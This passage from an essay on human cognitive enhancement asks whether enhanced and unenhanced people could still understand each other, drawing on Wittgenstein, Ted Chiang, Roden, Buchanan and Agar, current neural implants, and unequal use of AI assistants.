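The last group of cases is about memory. Henry Molaison had brain surgery for epilepsy in the 1950s and could no longer form new long-term memories. He could chat with a visitor for hours, but the next day the visitor had to start again as a stranger. At the other extreme is Funes, a character in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, who remembers the shape of the clouds on a particular morning and needs a whole day to recall a whole day. (Danaher says that Borges based Funes on a patient of the psychologist Alexander Luria, but Borges published the story in 1942 and Luria's book about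 the patient came out in 1968.)

Luria's patient Solomon Shereshevsky is better evidence than Funes because he was real. He could recall long lists of words years after hearing them. But each word also called up vivid images, which crowded in and made ordinary passages hard to follow, and he struggled with metaphors. So a person with an unusual mind can have trouble even with a language they grew up speaking. But researchers have since studied people who can remember what they did on almost any date in their adult lives, and these people hold ordinary conversations. Shereshevsky's difficulty therefore seems to have come more from the images than from how much he remembered.

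### Wittgenstein's lion

Danaher supports the link between bodies and language with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark about a lion, which Danaher changes to a tiger. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, gives the original German, "Wenn ein Löwe sprechen könnte, wir könnten ihn nicht verstehn", and Elizabeth Anscombe's translation, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him."

Sandis calls the remark one of Wittgenstein's most quoted and least understood. Two remarks earlier, Wittgenstein describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a strange country but still can't understand its people. The traveller doesn't know their traditions, so he can't tell what their words and gestures are for. Wittgenstein says the problem isn't that he doesn't know what they are saying to themselves. Readers often take the lion remark to be about animal minds instead, and some complain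 that Wittgenstein would have known better if he had watched real lions.

If that is the right comparison, the lion would puzzle us because we share so little of its life, and access to its private experiences wouldn't be enough. This supports Cabrera and Weckert's view that communication depends on more than vocabulary, and suggests that enhanced people would be easier to understand than lions as long as they took part in ordinary life. If a neighbour with a brain implant still pays rent, queues at the post office and worries about her mother, other people have plenty of ways to work out what she means.

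### Who would fail to understand whom?

Writers on enhancement often speak of a single communication gap, but at least three different things could happen.

Enhanced and unenhanced people might be unable to understand each other, much as Wittgenstein said we could not understand a lion if it could talk. This is the least likely outcome for people enhanced as adults, because they would remember life before enhancement. It is more plausible for people whose parents had them altered before birth, but even they would probably grow up around unenhanced people.

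Enhanced people would understand everyone, but unenhanced people would not always understand them. A similar gap already exists between adults and small children. Enhanced speakers might still misjudge what other people find difficult, as experts do with beginners. They would also have an advantage in any negotiation, because only they could follow both sides' reasoning.

*Separate languages or media.* The enhanced communicate in a way that the unenhanced can't. Each group might be able to understand the other's ideas, but the two groups seldom exchange them.

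The third outcome could come about through convenience alone. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that speakers of all of them convey about 39 bits of information a second. If implants let an enhanced team exchange ideas faster than that, including an unenhanced colleague would slow the team down, because its members would have to say everything aloud.

| Speed of the implants compared with speech | Time to hold the ten-minute discussion aloud |
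|---|---|
| 2 times | 20 minutes |
| 10 times | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100 times | 16 hours 40 minutes |

If the enhanced members of a team could communicate with each other twice as fast as speech, they might still speak aloud out of consideration for an unenhanced colleague. At a hundred times the speed of speech, they would probably hold the discussion without her and send her a summary, even if she could have understood every word. She would then depend on whoever wrote the summary for her knowledge of the discussion.

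In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil predicted that in 2099, people without neural implants would be unable to participate meaningfully in conversations with people who had them. He didn't say whether those without implants would be too slow or would lack the necessary concepts.

### Crumbs from the table

Ted Chiang's short story *Catching crumbs from the table* (2000) gives the most detailed picture of enhanced and unenhanced people communicating through separate media. It takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal that has not received a report of original research for 25 years. "Metahumans" now do the research and share their findings by "digital neural transfer", which human brains can't receive. The journals can publish only second-hand accounts in human language, and even the most brilliant human scientists find these accounts puzzling.

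In the story, the split grew wider. Scientists without neural transfer couldn't fully understand earlier work or use the tools for new research, while metahumans kept improving neural transfer and relied on it more. Human scientists who didn't give up turned to interpretation. Some decipher translated papers, some take metahuman devices apart to find out how they work, and others observe metahuman laboratories from a distance. They have made some progress. For example, experiments have confirmed one team's reading of a ten-year-old paper on genetics.

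Enhancement also divides families. A child can become a metahuman only if the parents choose a gene therapy before the embryo's brain starts to develop. They must then either let the child use neural transfer and watch the child "grow incomprehensible to them", or forbid it and deprive the child of the only culture that suits a metahuman mind. Almost no parents choose the therapy any more.

Chiang stipulates that the translations are poor. Metahumans clever enough to make the discoveries might be able to explain them well, if they wanted to. The editorial suggests that they don't think much about human concerns. It says that a therapy to let people upgrade their minds gradually may be possible, but that metahumans might never think of looking for one. The gap might last because metahumans have little reason to close it, even if they bear no ill will and there is no limit on what people could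 understand.

Deaf families have faced a choice somewhat like the one in the story. A cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve, helps a child born deaf most when surgeons fit it early. Some deaf parents have feared that a child with an implant would leave the signing community. The documentary *Sound and Fury* (2000) follows one such couple, who refused an implant for their young daughter Heather. A few years later they changed their minds, and both Heather and her mother received implants. Heather learned to speak and went on signing. This is only one family, but it shows that a child can join the hearing world without losing touch with her parents if the family still shares a language.

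The majority can also learn the minority's language. On the island of Martha's Vineyard in Massachusetts, hereditary deafness was common until the early twentieth century, and in one town about one person in 25 was born deaf. The anthropologist Nora Groce found that hearing islanders had routinely learned to sign. Unlike signing, however, the neural transfer in Chiang's story cannot be learned.

### Would relationships survive?

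The philosopher Nicholas Agar and his co-author Johnny McDonald used the biblical story of Job to question the promises of radical enhancement. Job's ten children die when God allows Satan to test him, and he later has ten more. A loving father wouldn't regard the new children as making up for the ones who died. Likewise, enhanced people might find new friends and richer pleasures, but these wouldn't replace the relationships they had outgrown.

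The comparison is a good answer to anyone who only adds up the benefits. However, Job's children died, while the enhanced woman's husband is still alive. The couple could also become enhanced together. And people already outgrow friendships when they get an education or move abroad, yet nobody concludes that they should have stayed at home.

Relationships don't always depend on equal conversation. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has written about her close and loving relationship with her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and can't speak. An unenhanced parent and an enhanced child might also stay close, though the parent might find it hard to be the one who can't keep up.

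In the film *Her*, which Danaher cites as an example of diverging lifeworlds, a man called Theodore loses his relationship with Samantha, an intelligent operating system, even though he can follow most of what she tells him. He understands, and is hurt by, the news that she is talking to thousands of others at the same moment and is in love with hundreds of them.

### Choosing what one cannot imagine

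The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can't know what it is like without having it and it changes what they care about. One of her examples is becoming a vampire. Existing vampires say it is wonderful, but they judge it by what vampires care about, and a human can't imagine their life well enough to tell whether she would want it.

Some enhancements might be transformative in this way. A person could learn everything about the surgery and its risks and still not know what an enhanced life would be like. More information would fill some gaps in her knowledge, but others might be impossible to fill until she had the enhancement. If the whole point of an enhancement is a kind of experience or value that she can't conceive of beforehand, she can't weigh it against what she would give up, and it is hard to see how her consent could be informed.

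This objection is serious for some enhancements but weak for others. A man who wants to remember his patients' names, for example, knows what he is asking for. People also make transformative choices now, such as having a first child. They ask parents they trust, and nobody thinks they must first be able to imagine parenthood fully.

Asking enhanced people works only if they can explain what they have gained. If they can't, or if the enhancement itself makes them enthusiastic, their recommendation is weak evidence, like the vampires'. A reversible implant would help, because people could use it for a month, switch it off and describe the month to others while unenhanced. If they then chose to switch it back on, their judgement would be better evidence than that of someone who had never switched it off. They might not retain the new ideas after switching it off, but they could at least report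 that.

### Roden's disconnection thesis

Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, argues that if we can't evaluate enhanced lives in advance, we have a reason to try to create them in order to find out. He begins with a dilemma. Our technology might one day produce posthumans, descendants of ours who are no longer human. Ignoring that possibility would be irresponsible, but we may be unable to judge whether it would be good, because posthumans might be too different from us.

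Roden thinks that people become posthuman by leaving a system, and that there is no human essence for them to lose. He calls this system the "Wide Human". It is the network of people, languages, institutions and machines that depend on one another, and it includes even a toothbrush. A descendant of this network becomes posthuman when technical change allows it to function and reproduce outside the network, which Roden calls a disconnection. A woman with a superb memory implant would still be part of the Wide Human if the implant needed human factories and surgeons.

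Disconnection is therefore different from a failure of communication. Posthumans might live independently and still talk with us, while an enhanced mathematician might be impossible to follow yet still depend on the electricity supply. But Roden thinks a failure of communication could cause disconnection. He imagines that people who think and communicate in a rich format without sentences might drift away from everyone who still needs language, much as a new species separates from an old one.

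Roden is more hopeful than Vinge that we could understand posthumans. He argues that if humans have no essence, we can't be essentially unable to understand posthumans, so nothing makes them uninterpretable to us in principle. But he accepts that unaltered people might fail to understand them. In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an earlier summary of the essay, he makes a similar reply to Davidson's doubts about untranslatable languages. He says Davidson's argument shows at most that somebody could interpret posthumans, not that we could.

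Roden also thinks disconnection may happen gradually, and the technology that creates posthumans might create go-betweens who can think both with and without sentences. China Miéville's novel *Embassytown*, which opens Danaher's post, has similar go-betweens. Its aliens speak two words at once and understand only speech that comes from a single mind, so people talk to them through engineered pairs of twins who share an empathic link. In real life, hearing children of deaf parents often interpret for their families. Go-betweens could help a lot, but everyone else would have to trust their translations.

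Roden's final step is the most doubtful. He argues that nobody can predict the important features of posthuman life before a disconnection happens, and that because we need to evaluate that life, we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman ourselves. The obvious objection is that a bad disconnection could be disastrous and impossible to undo. Roden replies that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including giving up technology. He adds that a milder rule would require evidence of danger, which will appear only when the technology is nearly ready. For example, nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted from George Boole's work on logic what computers would do.

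Still, curiosity about an outcome can be a poor reason to bring it about. Wanting to know how a new virus would spread through a city, for example, is not a good reason to release it. People could take small, reversible steps and learn from each one, which would fit Roden's milder rule. They might never learn what full disconnection is like this way, but they would lose much less if things went badly.

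### Would the enhanced count for more?

Danaher worries that people who can't understand one another's lives may stop caring about one another's interests and only compete. That seems too pessimistic, since people who barely share a language still trade and make agreements. But a society would also have to decide whether enhanced people were still everyone else's moral equals.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks enhanced and unenhanced people would have equal moral status. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he treats being a person as a threshold. On one common view, a person is someone who can reason about what to do and hold others accountable. Everyone who can do this has the same moral status, and reasoning better doesn't raise it. Society already treats a brilliant judge and a man who struggles to plan his week as equals in this sense. Enhancement would make people more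 capable, but Buchanan finds it hard to see what a higher moral status could be.

Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that the threshold might be weaker than Buchanan thinks. A language school puts students with slightly different abilities in the same intermediate Spanish class, but moves a student who improves enough to the advanced class. Similarly, perhaps everyone alive today has the same moral status, and a sufficiently enhanced being would have a higher one. Agar borrows an example from Jeff McMahan: if it is sometimes right to sacrifice one innocent person to save a very large number, it might still be wrong to sacrifice a being with higher status to save the same number of people.

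Nobody can describe what would qualify a being for the higher status, and Agar says we should expect this. If the qualification is a mental ability, he argues, people who lack it can't fully understand it, because anyone who fully understood the reasoning could do it. He suggests deferring to sincere beings who reason better than we do, as a student defers to mathematicians who tell her that 0.999… equals 1.

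That example works against him, because mathematicians can explain their answer. One third is 0.333…, and three times that is 0.999…, so 0.999… must equal 1. A student who still finds the result strange can follow each step. Agar's higher beings would ask people to accept a lower status for reasons that nobody below them could check, and the higher beings would benefit if people agreed. People may also be able to understand why an ability matters without having it, as Milligan knew what sight was for even though he couldn't see.

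Agar argues that we shouldn't create such beings, because their needs would take precedence over ours and we have no duty to create them. Buchanan can agree that creating them would be unwise but deny that they would have a higher status. Unless people had an explanation of that higher status that they could examine, they would have good reason to keep treating everyone above Buchanan's threshold as equals.

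### What can implants and drugs do now?

The brain implants people use today mostly restore abilities that illness or injury has taken away. Cochlear implants have given some hearing to hundreds of thousands of people. In a trial published in October 2025, 32 people who had lost their central vision were tested a year after receiving an implant under the retina, and 26 could see meaningfully better. The device works with a camera in a pair of glasses and doesn't give them ordinary sight.

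Some implants narrow a communication gap by restoring a person's ability to communicate. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, described a man with motor neurone disease whose speech had become very hard to understand. Electrodes in his brain recorded signals as he tried to speak, and a computer turned them into words with up to 97.5% accuracy. He communicated at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of the speed of normal conversation.

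There is less evidence that devices can add abilities. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues improved epilepsy patients' performance on a memory test by about 37% by stimulating their brains with patterns of brain activity recorded when they had remembered correctly. Many people with epilepsy have memory problems, so the result doesn't show that an implant could give a healthy person an exceptional memory.

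Drugs improve healthy people's mental performance only slightly. A 2020 review by Carl Roberts and colleagues found gains of about 0.12 standard deviations from modafinil and about 0.21 from methylphenidate. On an IQ scale, that would be two or three points, far too few to make anyone hard to talk to.

In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere gave five people something close to a new sensory experience. They used lasers to stimulate individual cells in the participants' eyes, which let them see a colour that no ordinary light can produce. The participants described it as an extraordinarily intense blue-green. They also compared it with ordinary colours by adding white light until it matched one of them. People who will never see the colour can still learn something about it from these reports. But it is similar to colours they already know, and a sense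 unlike any they have might be harder to describe.

Chiang's neural transfer is much further away. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, two people watched a simple game like Tetris and sent a third person their decisions about whether to rotate a block. A cap of electrodes read each decision from the sender's brain, and a magnetic pulse delivered it to the receiver's. The five groups made the right choice about 81% of the time, but each message carried only a yes or no, and speaking would have been quicker and more reliable.

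### Do AI assistants already create such a gap?

AI assistants are a far more common way to extend what a person can do, and people use them unequally. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, including 58% of those under 30 and 10% of those aged 65 or over. People with degrees were much more likely to have used it than people who had not gone beyond high school. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and they include people who tried ChatGPT only once, which hardly enhances a person.

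Differences in performance can shrink among people who have an assistant. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour. The least experienced and least skilled improved by 34%, while the best barely improved. In effect, agents received some of their best colleagues' advice through the assistant. Agents without it fell behind, but they could catch up as soon as the company gave it to them.

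An AI assistant can still make communication harder. If a landlord's AI drafts a ten-page contract in a minute, a tenant without one may need an evening to read it and may miss the clause that matters. The landlord may not understand the contract either, since people can produce good work with AI's help while learning little from it. The tenant's difficulty comes from the length of the document and her lack of legal knowledge. She and the landlord have the same kind of body and senses, and they could still settle most of the matter by talking.

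The comparison with enhancement is weak so far, because assistants write in ordinary language and the tenant could ask one to explain the contract, whereas the people in Chiang's story had no way to receive neural transfer. The gap would become more like the one in the story if people let their assistants negotiate with one another in a format that only assistants could read. The tenant would then need an assistant to take part at all, and she would have to trust its account of what she had agreed to.
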